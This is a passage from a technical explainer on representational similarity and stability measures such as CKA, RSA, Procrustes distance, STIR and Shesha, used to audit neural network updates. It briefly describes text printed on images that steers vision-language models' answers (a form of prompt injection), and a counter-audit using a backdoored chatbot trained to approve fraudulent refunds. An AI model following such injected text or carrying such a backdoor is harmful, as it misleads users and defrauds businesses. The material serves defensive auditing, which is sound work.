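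In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found that some of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently for the reason just described. They also define a distance between output distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It uses differences in log-probability, which can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. In the example, the first model's probabilities for "dog" and "car" differ by only 0.00005, but their logarithms differ by 10.

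When outputs match but the similarity score is low, an auditor may have found a real difference that the test inputs don't reveal. A sensible next step is to compare the probabilities of the less likely answers, if the developer provides them.

### High scores after a layer loses useful information

The opposite error is more dangerous in a safety audit. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure needs both sensitivity (it detects changes that affect what a model can do) and specificity (it ignores changes that don't).

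To test sensitivity, they took the last layer of BERT, an early Transformer language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. (Raju's deletion experiment removes the leading component instead.) As they deleted components, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the score showed a bigger difference than it typically shows between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

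| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It had lost more than half of that advantage by the time CKA showed a detectable change.

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the representation, failed the specificity test, although it looks best in this table. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of two BERT models that differed only in their random start. On this measure, the two layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA could separate layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were four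 or five apart.

These thresholds depend on using separately trained models as the baseline. An auditor who compares a model with its own update can use a stricter baseline, because the two versions share a random initialization, and CKA might then detect a smaller loss. The ranking of the measures is more informative than the percentages.

Ding and colleagues then ran a broader set of tests. They took the most accurate of many representations as a reference and checked whether distance from it correlated with the difference in accuracy. When the representations came from different layers, Spearman's correlation on one of the language probes was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.76 for projection-weighted CCA. When the representations differed in how many components remained, the correlations were 0.75, 0.86 and 0.87, respectively. Procrustes distance was a close second in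 both cases.

Similarity scores tracked accuracy on unusual inputs less closely. In 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, similarity on ordinary sentences correlated with accuracy on misleading sentences at between 0.46 and 0.57. When the pretraining seed varied too, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test with antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on a test with numbers. For image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations were about 0.05. High similarity on everyday inputs is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail on the same inputs.

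Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from the brains of monkeys doing a task. At each step they tested whether a classifier could read the task information from the adjusted noise as well as from the recordings.

For one of the five sets of recordings, noise with a CKA score close to 1 still contained less task information than the recordings did. No single score counted as good for every measure and every set. For one set of recordings, the score needed to recover 90% of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With an angular version of Procrustes similarity, 0.5 was enough for that set, but another set needed 0.8.

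This happens because both measures weight components by variance, CKA more strongly than Procrustes similarity. Models P and L share only their topic neuron, yet their CKA was 0.988 and their Procrustes similarity was 0.90. The angular version that Cloos and colleagues use converts Procrustes similarity s to 1 − (2/π) arccos(s), which gives 0.71. The conversion adds no information, but it spreads out scores near the top of the scale, where a reader could easily dismiss a small difference.

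Cloos and colleagues also tried to find data that scored high on one measure and low on another. For the recordings they tested, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This is a reason to report Procrustes alongside CKA. However, optimized noise is an extreme case, and training may rarely produce anything like it.

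No overall similarity score can replace a direct test of a capability that matters. If an auditor worries that an update has removed a model's ability to recognise fraud, it is better to train the same kind of probe on each version and compare the probes' accuracy. Harvey and colleagues define a measure of agreement between readouts for a single target, which serves a similar purpose.

### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

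Two representations that have nothing to do with each other should have a CKA of about zero. They often don't. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for two matrices of independent random numbers. When both have d columns and n rows, it reduces to

CKA ≈ d/(d + n + 1).

For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the score for pure noise is:

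| Inputs | CKA between unrelated random representations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 |

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of a row with itself, a sum of squares that comes to about 4,096 when the row has 4,096 random values of variance 1. An entry off the diagonal is a sum of positive and negative products that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 64. The diagonal is large in every model, whatever the inputs mean. With 500 inputs, it accounts for 89% of the matrix's squared norm, so CKA mostly compares the two models' diagonals.

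Scores for real representations are less inflated than this, because the neurons are correlated and their activity varies in fewer directions than there are neurons. But an auditor can't tell from a raw score of 0.9 how much of it comes from the diagonal. A wider layer can also score higher than a narrower one just because it is wider.

The standard remedy is debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues described in an updated version of their paper. It leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match. Its values run from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about zero on average. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* confirmed this by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others of up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

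They then compared two image networks with human brain responses to the same pictures, using fMRI recordings for 720 pictures and MEG recordings for 1,854. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA for MEG was the same before and after shuffling, so it gave no evidence of a shared response to the pictures. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct pairing. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data.

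RSA avoids this bias because it uses only the distances between different inputs, leaving out the diagonal of the distance matrix. Its average score over all possible reorderings of the inputs is exactly zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that the baseline for Procrustes similarity, like CKA's, rises with layer width.

The same 2026 paper turns the shuffling control into a general correction that works for any measure. As in the randomization test for RSA, the analyst recomputes the score after shuffling one model's inputs, in this case 200 times. The results form a null distribution for two representations with no relationship. The analyst then pools them with the real score and takes a cutoff τ near the top 5%. If the real score is s and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

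(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. With a cutoff of 0.90, for instance, a raw score of 0.93 becomes 0.3 and a raw score of 0.89 becomes 0.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates similarity scores. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't correct for this, so the analyst has to apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, take the best score over all pairs, and build the null distribution from those best scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for all its measures.

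The correction has changed one prominent finding. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the representations of different networks converge as the networks become more capable, even when one processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure of how many nearest neighbours each input has in common in the two models. As language models become more capable, their nearest neighbours match those in vision models more closely, but there is little evidence that the models converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs.

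Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling the inputs assumes that they are interchangeable. If an auditor's 500 inputs are 50 questions in ten wordings each, the shuffle has to keep each question's wordings together. Shuffling also tests only whether two representations are related at all. A model and its updated version almost always are, so a test for drift needs a null distribution built from harmless changes.

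### Inputs that hide the difference

Even with plenty of inputs and a debiased score, the choice of inputs can make different models look alike. Suppose one model sorts messages by topic and another sorts them by length. If the auditor's refund requests are all long and the weather questions are all short, both models produce the same two clusters, and RSA and CKA both equal 1. If the auditor adds short refund requests and long weather questions so that all four combinations are equally common, CKA drops to 0, and RSA drops to −0.5 when there is one message of each combination.

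The first result is accurate for the inputs the auditor used, but it misleads because two properties that the models treat differently always occur together in those inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites a 2022 proposal by Cui and colleagues for removing the effect of shared input structure from RSA and CKA scores with regression. This can help when the auditor knows what the shared structure is, but it can't separate topic from length if they coincide in every input. The auditor then has to collect different inputs.

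Shared structure may also explain a result from Davari and colleagues. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorise random labels for the same images and one that was not trained at all. CKA between the normally trained network and each of the others was high in the early layers, although their features there were very different and not equally useful. The early layers may have preserved much of the structure of the images, which was the same for all three networks.

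*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined how well similarity between models on one set of inputs predicts their similarity on another. It computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. For each pair of datasets, it then correlated the 2,016 scores from one with the 2,016 from the other. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

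Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity had consistent scores across datasets, whereas pairs in the middle of the range varied most. This is partly because a score that averages close to 1 has little room to vary. Even so, an auditor can't rely on a middling score from one dataset, which is exactly the kind they would want to interpret. RSA and a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours gave similar results, so switching between them wouldn't help.

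The training objective mattered most. Similarities between models were most consistent across datasets when the models had learned from unlabelled images, and less consistent when they had learned from labels or captions. Neither architecture nor size appeared to be a major factor. On datasets from a single domain, the similarity of two models was strongly related to how closely they matched in task performance. This relationship varied widely on datasets that mixed several domains, and was consistently weak on specialised ones, such as medical images.

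All 64 models process images, so the findings may not transfer directly to language models. They still give auditors a reason to compute the score separately for each kind of input that matters and report the spread. A single average over refund requests, weather questions and chemistry questions could hide a large change in one of them.

### Does any measure win throughout?

Each measure discussed so far has done well in some tests and badly in others. *ReSi*, a benchmark, compares them more systematically, testing 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

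The main difficulty in such a comparison is that nobody knows the true similarity of two representations. *ReSi* therefore uses six tests in which researchers have an independent reason to expect some representations to be more alike than others. In two tests, the models differ only in their random seed, and a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. In three more, the researchers trained groups of models differently, and a good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how far the models could rely on a planted shortcut, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs. In the last test, a good measure should rate layers that are close together in a network as more similar than those far apart.

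These results are for one language model, BERT, on film reviews and one image model, ResNet18, on photographs. The group tests use a score that reaches 1 when the measure separates the groups perfectly. The other tests use Spearman's correlation, where higher values are better.

| Test | RSA, text | CKA, text | Procrustes, text | RSA, images | CKA, images | Procrustes, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
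| Difference in accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Planted shortcuts | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

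In the row on shortcuts, all three measures identified which image models had learned to rely on a shortcut, but none did so reliably for BERT. An auditor using these measures could therefore fail to distinguish a language model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons from one that doesn't. The scores also tracked differences in accuracy poorly for both image models and BERT. The best result was 0.36, for CKA on images.

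No measure ranked first in all three domains. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a less common measure, ranked first for images. For each input, it finds the nearest neighbours in both models, then divides the number of neighbours the models share by the number found in either. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, and RSA didn't stand out. Two versions of Procrustes distance gave substantially different results, although they differ only in whether the analyst rescales the matrices.

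For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that compares tables of distances. Either is a reasonable starting point, but five of the six tests use only the final hidden layer, and every model in the benchmark is a classifier. An audit of a chatbot may involve other layers and tasks.

Ding and colleagues suggest that auditors run a check on the actual system, which they call a counter-audit. The auditor takes models with a known difference in behaviour, such as one with a planted backdoor and one without, and tests whether the chosen measure can be used to tell them apart. For example, a developer might supply a version of its chatbot deliberately trained to approve fraudulent refunds. If that version's CKA with the normal chatbot is no lower than a harmless update's, then CKA on those inputs can't rule out that kind of tampering.

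## What representational stability means: perturbing inputs, training runs and labels

To claim that a representation is stable, an analyst needs to specify what they perturb, what should stay the same, and how they measure sameness. For example, "the representation of refund requests is stable" could mean that each request keeps its position after a spelling mistake, that the distances between requests stay the same after retraining, or that a probe still recognises the requests after its training labels change. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

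Let X be the original representation and X′ the representation after a perturbation. Let T be whatever should stay the same, such as the rows themselves, the RDM, each input's nearest neighbours or a probe's predictions. With a score s, stability is the average of

s(T(X), T(X′))

over random draws of the perturbation.

The choice of T can reverse the result. In the first worked example, the refund requests A and B were 1.41 apart. Suppose writing a message in capitals adds 5 to its first coordinate. Every row then moves by more than three times that distance, but the Euclidean distances between rows don't change, so the RDM is perfectly stable. A classifier trained on ordinary messages might fail on capitalised ones, while a search for the closest match among the capitalised messages would work as well as before.

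Studies of similarity and input stability usually use the same kind of score s, such as RSA or CKA, but apply it to different pairs of matrices. Given inputs D, a similarity study compares two models by computing s(m₁(D), m₂(D)). An input stability study compares one model's representations of D and a changed set of inputs D′ by computing s(m(D), m(D′)).

A stability score computed with CKA also has CKA's weaknesses. Models P and L, which share only their topic neuron, had a CKA of 0.988. If a perturbation replaced P's politeness values with L's length values, P's stability score would also be 0.988, even though all the information about politeness would be gone.

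### Shared invariances: a stability score made from CKA

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) presented an early stability measure built this way in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They wanted to know whether two networks are unaffected by the same changes to an image. They use "invariance" to mean a change to the input that leaves a network's representation unaltered, so an invariance is a property of the network rather than of the measure.

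They start with a reference network and a set of photographs. For each photograph, they take an image of random pixels and adjust it by gradient descent until the reference network represents it almost exactly as it represents the photograph. The two images can look nothing alike, but the reference network barely distinguishes them. Then they run both sets through a second network, the target, and compute the linear CKA between the target's two sets of representations. They call the average over several sets STIR, for Similarity Through Inverted Representations:

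STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA(m₂(D), m₂(D′)), where m₁(D′) ≈ m₁(D).

The perturbation is therefore a change that the reference network m₁ ignores, the target's representation should stay the same, and CKA is the score.

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They trained some normally and others adversarially, meaning on images with small changes chosen to cause errors.

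| Pair of networks | CKA between the networks | STIR in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained normally | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Both trained adversarially | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.509 with the adversarial network as reference, 0.405 with the normal one |

The two normally trained networks have a slightly higher CKA score than the two adversarially trained ones, but the adversarially trained pair has a clearly higher STIR score. The networks' predictions on the reconstructed images support the STIR result. The adversarially trained networks agreed with each other about 90% of the time, compared with 52% in one direction and 35% in the other for the normally trained pair.

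Nanda and colleagues conclude that existing similarity measures cannot capture shared invariance, because these measures are computed only from a network's responses to given inputs, and finding out what a network ignores requires changing the inputs. The argument is sound, but it concerns the inputs rather than the formula. Both columns of scores in the table are linear CKA, so the auditor who gets 0.967 and the auditor who gets about 0.6 are applying the same measure to different pairs of matrices.

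The analyst's choice of perturbation matters just as much. The reference network represents many images the same way, and Nanda and colleagues normally use whichever one they reach from random pixels. When they instead searched for the image that most changed the target network's representation, STIR fell below 0.1 for all three pairs, including the adversarially trained one. Both tests used the same networks and the same score, and both required the perturbation to leave the reference network's representation unchanged.

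These reconstructed images are also called model metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues in which people could still recognise some images reconstructed from a network's early layers, but those from deeper layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adds that other networks also have trouble recognising a network's metamers, which suggests that each network ignores changes that other networks respond to. Few users will submit an image like this, so a low STIR is weak evidence of trouble in ordinary use. A low STIR is more worrying if someone might search for such inputs on purpose.

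Nanda and colleagues suggest that regulators could use STIR to check whether an update preserves a model's invariances. They simulated updates by training a network on 5,000 images, then 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. STIR between successive versions rose with more data and then levelled off. They also found that networks trained with three different methods had similar resistance to small adversarial changes but only moderate shared invariance, with STIR at around 0.5. An update could therefore change which perturbations a model is invariant to without changing its robustness score.

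### Changing the inputs: answers that hold while embeddings move

Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often check whether small changes to an image alter the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) also examined the activations. They shifted, cropped, shrank and rotated images, and in some cases printed text on them, then applied four diagnostics.

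Embedding stability is the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for the original and altered images, measured at five positions in the prompt and answer. The baseline for comparison is control drift, the distance between the vectors for unrelated images. The third diagnostic, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring image patches, so it rises when adjacent patches become less alike. The last, drift-to-prior, tests whether altering an image moves the model towards its answer for a blank image.

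The main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, on multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench.

| Change to the image | Answers that changed | Drift as a share of control drift |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Shrinking | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text naming an answer | 19.2% | 77.7% |

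The text, such as "Answer is B", always named an option the model had not chosen. It left more than 80% of answers unchanged, but on average it shifted the embedding by more than three quarters of the typical distance between unrelated images. Wani and colleagues take this as evidence that stable answers can hide unstable representations.

The 77.7% was measured at a position where the model answers in its own words and the analyst averages the vectors of those words, so a model that makes the same choice in different words will still show drift. The changed answers in the table come from a separate procedure that scores the fixed options. Wani and colleagues acknowledge the effect of wording and base their conclusions on other positions, including two that they read before the model starts to answer. At those two positions, the text lowered cosine similarity with the original to 0.866 for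 open questions and 0.918 for multiple-choice ones, compared with 0.989 and 0.995 for shifts. The text still had by far the largest effect, but a similarity of 0.918 is a much smaller change than a move most of the way to an unrelated image.

Drift also varies widely around the average. Its standard deviation is 88.6% of control drift, so some images must have moved further than the typical distance between unrelated images, and others much less.

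The size of the drift also varies between models. In Gemma-3-4B, at the same free-answer position, the text produced a drift of 0.042, which is 18% of the control value of 0.229. Yet it changed 20.3% of that model's answers, about the same share as in Qwen3-VL-2B. An auditor who relied on drift would therefore wrongly expect one model to be much easier to mislead than the other.

A model that can read has good reason to represent an image differently once it contains the words "Answer is B", though its answer shouldn't follow the instruction. Wani and colleagues tested two controls of the same size and shape, and found that random letters changed 6.4% of answers and an empty box changed 4.3%. Most of the effect on answers therefore comes from the text's meaning, and they describe this effect as a form of prompt injection. The drift in the representation may combine harmless recognition of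 the text with a harmful shift towards the wrong answer, and a single distance can't separate the two.

A hidden layer's representation can move any distance along a direction that later layers give no weight to without affecting the output. Nanda and colleagues' claim that high representational invariance is necessary for robustness is therefore too strong for hidden layers. Drift is more informative alongside the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the model's chosen option and the runner-up. Wani and colleagues track both. If an altered image moves the embedding and narrows the margin, the answer has become easier to overturn.

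The other diagnostics add less. In Qwen3-VL-2B, rotation lowered Dirichlet energy by an average of 73, but by only 67 when the answer changed, so a larger disturbance wasn't associated with more errors there. Among changed answers, the correlation between this measure and embedding drift was between 0.06 and 0.15 for the three perturbations reported. Drift-to-prior corrected some errors on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is present. The model almost always answers no when given a blank image, and altering the image pushed some false reports of objects towards no as well. Instability can therefore raise a model's score without improving its perception.

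Wani and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate than the 2-billion one, but text changed 27.0% of its answers, compared with 19.6% for the 8-billion model. Larger models were not reliably more stable, so an audit of a small variant can't replace an audit of a large one.

### Retraining: the same arrangement in new coordinates

Retraining a network from a different random start produces new weights, so an auditor may want to know whether earlier findings still apply. Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real?* that one obvious test can be very misleading. It correlates each coordinate's values in the two networks on the same inputs, then averages the correlations.

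Three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, differed only in their random seed. For each test image, the 512 activations just before the output layer were recorded. Reliability here is the share of the differences between images that would reappear under a new seed.

| Comparison between seeds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate, as recorded | 0.003 | 0.005 |
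| Each coordinate, after Procrustes alignment | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Distances between pairs of images | 0.823 | not computed |
| Linear CKA | 0.852 | 0.924 |

Coordinate by coordinate, the networks appear to have nothing in common. After a rotation or reflection, most of the structure matches.

Model P illustrates the cause. Its topic neuron has values (3, 3, −3, −3) for the four messages, and its politeness neuron has (1, −1, 1, −1). If retraining swapped the two neurons, each coordinate's values before and after retraining would have zero correlation, because the two neurons' values are uncorrelated. Every distance between messages would stay the same, and CKA would be 1.

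In a real network, the same freedom comes from the output layer. Rotating the activations leaves the outputs unchanged if the output layer's weights undo the rotation, so training at this layer doesn't favor any particular set of coordinates.

ResNet-18 restricts how the coordinates can be rotated. A function called a ReLU sets negative activations to zero before the final averaging, so all 512 coordinates are non-negative. Most rotations would make some of them negative, which this architecture can't produce. Li and Ni therefore describe the coordinates as only approximately arbitrary, and rely on measurement to determine how large the effect is.

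The alignment could have inflated the result, since a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles and can fit noise. Li and Ni guarded against this by choosing the rotation on half of the test images and measuring reliability on the other half. Reliability stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they used between 25% and 75% of the images to choose the rotation. Having too few inputs doesn't explain the CKA score either, since unrelated random representations with 512 columns and 5,000 rows would score about 0.09 by the approximation given earlier.

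If retraining only rotates a representation, a stability test that compares coordinates would mislead an auditor into reporting that retraining had destroyed it. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotation, so they are better suited to testing whether the arrangement of its points survived.

The coordinates can still matter, because a probe trained on one network is a list of weights, one for each coordinate. If a bank retrains its fraud model from a new seed and keeps the old probe, the probe will probably fail even though the arrangement of transactions is much the same. The bank can fit a new probe, or align the new representation to the old one and then reuse the old probe. The problem doesn't arise within a single checkpoint, because an input and its paraphrase have the same coordinates. An update that continues training from existing weights may also keep the coordinates roughly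 the same, though an auditor should check.

Li and Ni present their vision experiments as proofs of concept, and this one used three seeds and one architecture. High agreement on ordinary photographs also doesn't guarantee agreement under every perturbation. Networks trained from different seeds can arrange photographs almost identically and still be sensitive to different changes in them, as Nanda and colleagues' normally trained pair showed.

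### Changing the labels: P-StaT

*Stability* has another meaning in work on how language models represent truth. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called P-StaT. It draws on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who links rational belief to judgments that stay the same under small changes in context.

P-StaT uses statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some are true, some are false, and some are neither. Those that are neither come in two main kinds. Fictional statements are about invented things that a model has probably read about, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements use names generated for the study, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

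The researchers record a model's activations for each statement and train a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabel one group, for example by counting all the synthetic statements as true, and train the probe again. A retraction is a true statement that the original probe classified as true but the new one does not. They treat retractions as a more serious sign of instability than expansions, which are true statements that only the new probe classifies as true.

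Whether relabelling causes retractions depends on where the relabelled group lies. Suppose that on a single axis false statements are at −1 and true ones at 1, and that synthetic statements are relabelled as true. If the synthetic statements are at 0, moving the probe's threshold from 0.5 to −0.5 includes them and keeps every true statement. If they are at −3, the false statements lie between two groups labelled true, so any single threshold misclassifies some statements.

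Under the three-part definition, the perturbation is a change in labels, the probe's classifications of true statements should stay the same, and the score is the share of retractions. The activation matrix X never changes, so any comparison of X before and after relabeling would show perfect stability. P-StaT therefore uses "representational stability" to mean the stability of a boundary drawn through the representation, not of the representation itself.

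Across 21 language models, the median share of retractions was below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions. Dies and colleagues also ran a behavioural version, which puts the changed assumptions in the model's context and has it choose between fixed answers. The effect was much larger in this version. Median retraction rates for cities and word definitions were 49% to 67% with synthetic statements and 17% to 34% with fictional ones.

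They conclude that unfamiliar content generally disrupts truth judgments at least as much as familiar fiction does. Spelling is unlikely to explain the difference, since they matched one set of synthetic names to the letter patterns of the real statements and another to those of the fictional ones. The behavioural results support the conclusion well, but in the probe results the differences are small and the order of the conditions varies between domains. An earlier version of the paper, which tested sixteen models, reported that relabelling synthetic statements changed up to 40% of the probe's judgments on word definitions. That figure is a maximum and the later ones are medians, but an auditor should still be wary of treating either as a fixed property of language models.

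For an audit, the gap between the two versions matters more than the ordering. A probe that hardly moves when its labels change is poor evidence that a model will keep its answers when a user changes the assumptions. The behavioural test changes the prompt, and therefore the activations, while the probe test holds the activations fixed. The probe may also have an easier task, because with thousands of coordinates it may be able to include a new group without excluding many true statements.

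An auditor could use a list of the retracted statements to decide which claims to test more closely. In 15 of the 21 models, many of these statements involved rare terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio.

### Stable, and useless or wrong

A network that maps every input to nearly the same point is extremely stable but useless. Suppose all messages land about 0.001 apart near the point (5, 5), and a spelling mistake moves a message by another 0.001. The Euclidean movement is tiny and the cosine distance practically zero, so both scores indicate excellent stability. STIR has a related problem in principle because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a constant network ignores all changes and therefore shares every other network's invariances.

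Comparing the movement with control drift reveals the collapse, because unrelated messages are also about 0.001 apart, which makes the drift about 100%. CKA and RSA ignore overall scale, so they would compare whatever tiny differences remain and could give a high or a low score. If the collapse were complete, CKA would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. An auditor should therefore report both how far apart the inputs are and how far they move.

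That precaution won't catch a network that has lost just one distinction. In the bank's model that separates transactions by currency but not by fraud, misspelling a merchant's name might barely move the representation, and the control drift would look normal. To find the fault, the bank needs a probe for fraud or a second set of perturbations that should move the representation. "Please don't refund my order" should be further from "Please refund my order" than a version with a typo is. If both changes move the representation equally little, the model is insensitive rather than robust.

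The same shift can also be small or large depending on the comparison. If inputs are 0.50 apart on average, a shift of 0.05 is 10% of the typical distance, similar to the drift that rotation caused in Qwen3-VL-2B. But if an input's nearest neighbour is 0.06 away, the shift covers 83% of that gap. If the input moves straight towards the neighbour, it ends up 0.01 from the neighbour and 0.05 from where it started, so a system that looks up the closest stored record would return the wrong one. The lookup would still work if the input moved at right angles, because it would then be about 0.08 from the neighbour. With Euclidean distance, the lookup is sure to work in every direction only if the shift is less than half the gap, which is 0.03 here.

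Wani and colleagues compare drift with the distance between randomly chosen images. They note that pairs from the same category would be closer together, so the drift would look worse by comparison. The average distance is a reasonable baseline for a system that sorts messages into broad topics, but the distance to the nearest neighbour is better for one that matches faces or retrieves a customer's file.

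A stable answer can still be wrong, however well stability is measured. When Wani and colleagues shifted images by a few pixels, the answer was wrong both before and after the shift in 36% of cases. In most of these cases the wrong answer stayed the same, so a test that counted only changed answers would record them as successes. Such a test would also pass a bank's model that flagged every transaction from one country as fraud, however the customer spelled the details.

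Finally, a stability score depends on which perturbations it includes and in what proportions. Wani and colleagues made about 24 altered versions of each image, 16 of them small shifts or crops. Across all versions, 7.9% of answers changed, much closer to the rate for shifts than to the 19.2% for misleading text. Yet 37.6% of images had at least one version that changed the answer, and that figure would tend to rise with more versions. An auditor should choose perturbations that resemble what the system will encounter and report each kind separately. For example, a chatbot whose users write in several dialects should be tested on those dialects, because a high score for typing errors doesn't show that its answers are stable across dialects.

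## Feature-split stability: what Shesha measures

To measure feature-split stability, the analyst randomly divides the coordinates of X into two halves, builds an RDM from each, and checks how well the two RDMs agree. Raju calls this measure Shesha and uses it to define "geometric stability". The stability tests described so far change the inputs, the training run or the labels, whereas Shesha changes only which coordinates of the representation are used. An auditor who already has X can compute it without labels or a second model.

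### The calculation

Let A and B be two random halves of a layer's coordinates. The analyst computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs using only the coordinates in A, does the same for B, and takes Spearman's correlation between the two lists of distances. Averaging over K random splits gives

S(X) = (1/K) Σₖ ρ(D(Aₖ), D(Bₖ)),

where D(A) is the list of distances from half A and ρ is Spearman's correlation. Raju uses 30 splits, as does the example in the software guide, Shesha's *Unsupervised Metrics*. A score of 1 means that both halves always put the distances in the same order. A score near 0 means that the distances in one half say almost nothing about those in the other.

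Raju usually samples 1,600 inputs when there are more, which already produces 1,279,200 distances for each half. The estimates are repeatable. For 15 image networks on two datasets, drawing different random splits changed the score by 0.005 on average, and using 400 inputs instead of 1,600 changed it by 0.012.

Apart from the feature split, Shesha is ordinary RSA. It also resembles the noise ceiling, which compares complete RDMs from different subjects or training runs. But Raju points out that a representation with a Shesha score of 0.6 can still have a similarity of 1 with another model, so the score is not a ceiling.

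Multiplying X by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Reordering the neurons does too, apart from small differences due to which 30 random splits are drawn. Adding the same vector to every row changes the score, as it does for any measure based on cosine distance. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to roughly equal variance, also changes it. In one of Raju's synthetic tests, whitening lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.50.

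Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, Shesha can change when the analyst rotates the representation, because rotation changes the information in each half of the coordinates.

### A code stored twice

Model P from the earlier examples has one neuron for topic and one for politeness, so there is only one way to split it. In the topic half, messages on the same topic are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 2. Distances in the politeness half depend on politeness in the same way. Any two of the four messages that share a topic differ in politeness, so the two sets of distances partly disagree and the score is −0.5.

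Now suppose a layer stores this code twice, with a little independent noise in each copy. If U is model P's matrix, the new matrix is X = [U + N₁, U + N₂], where N₁ and N₂ are the noise. An analyst can rewrite X in sum-and-difference coordinates, replacing each neuron a and its copy b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The sums contain the topic and politeness values, while the differences contain only noise because those values cancel out.

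This change of coordinates is orthogonal, so it leaves XXᵀ unchanged, and CKA and RSA between the two versions are both 1. Four coordinates allow three splits, and the table gives the expected correlation for each when the noise is very small.

| Coordinates | One half | Other half | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Topic and politeness, copy 1 | Topic and politeness, copy 2 | 0.91 |
| Original | Topic copy 1, politeness copy 2 | Topic copy 2, politeness copy 1 | 0.91 |
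| Original | Both copies of topic | Both copies of politeness | −0.34 |
| Sum and difference | Both sums | Both differences | 0 |
| Sum and difference | Topic sum and difference | Politeness sum and difference | −0.34 |
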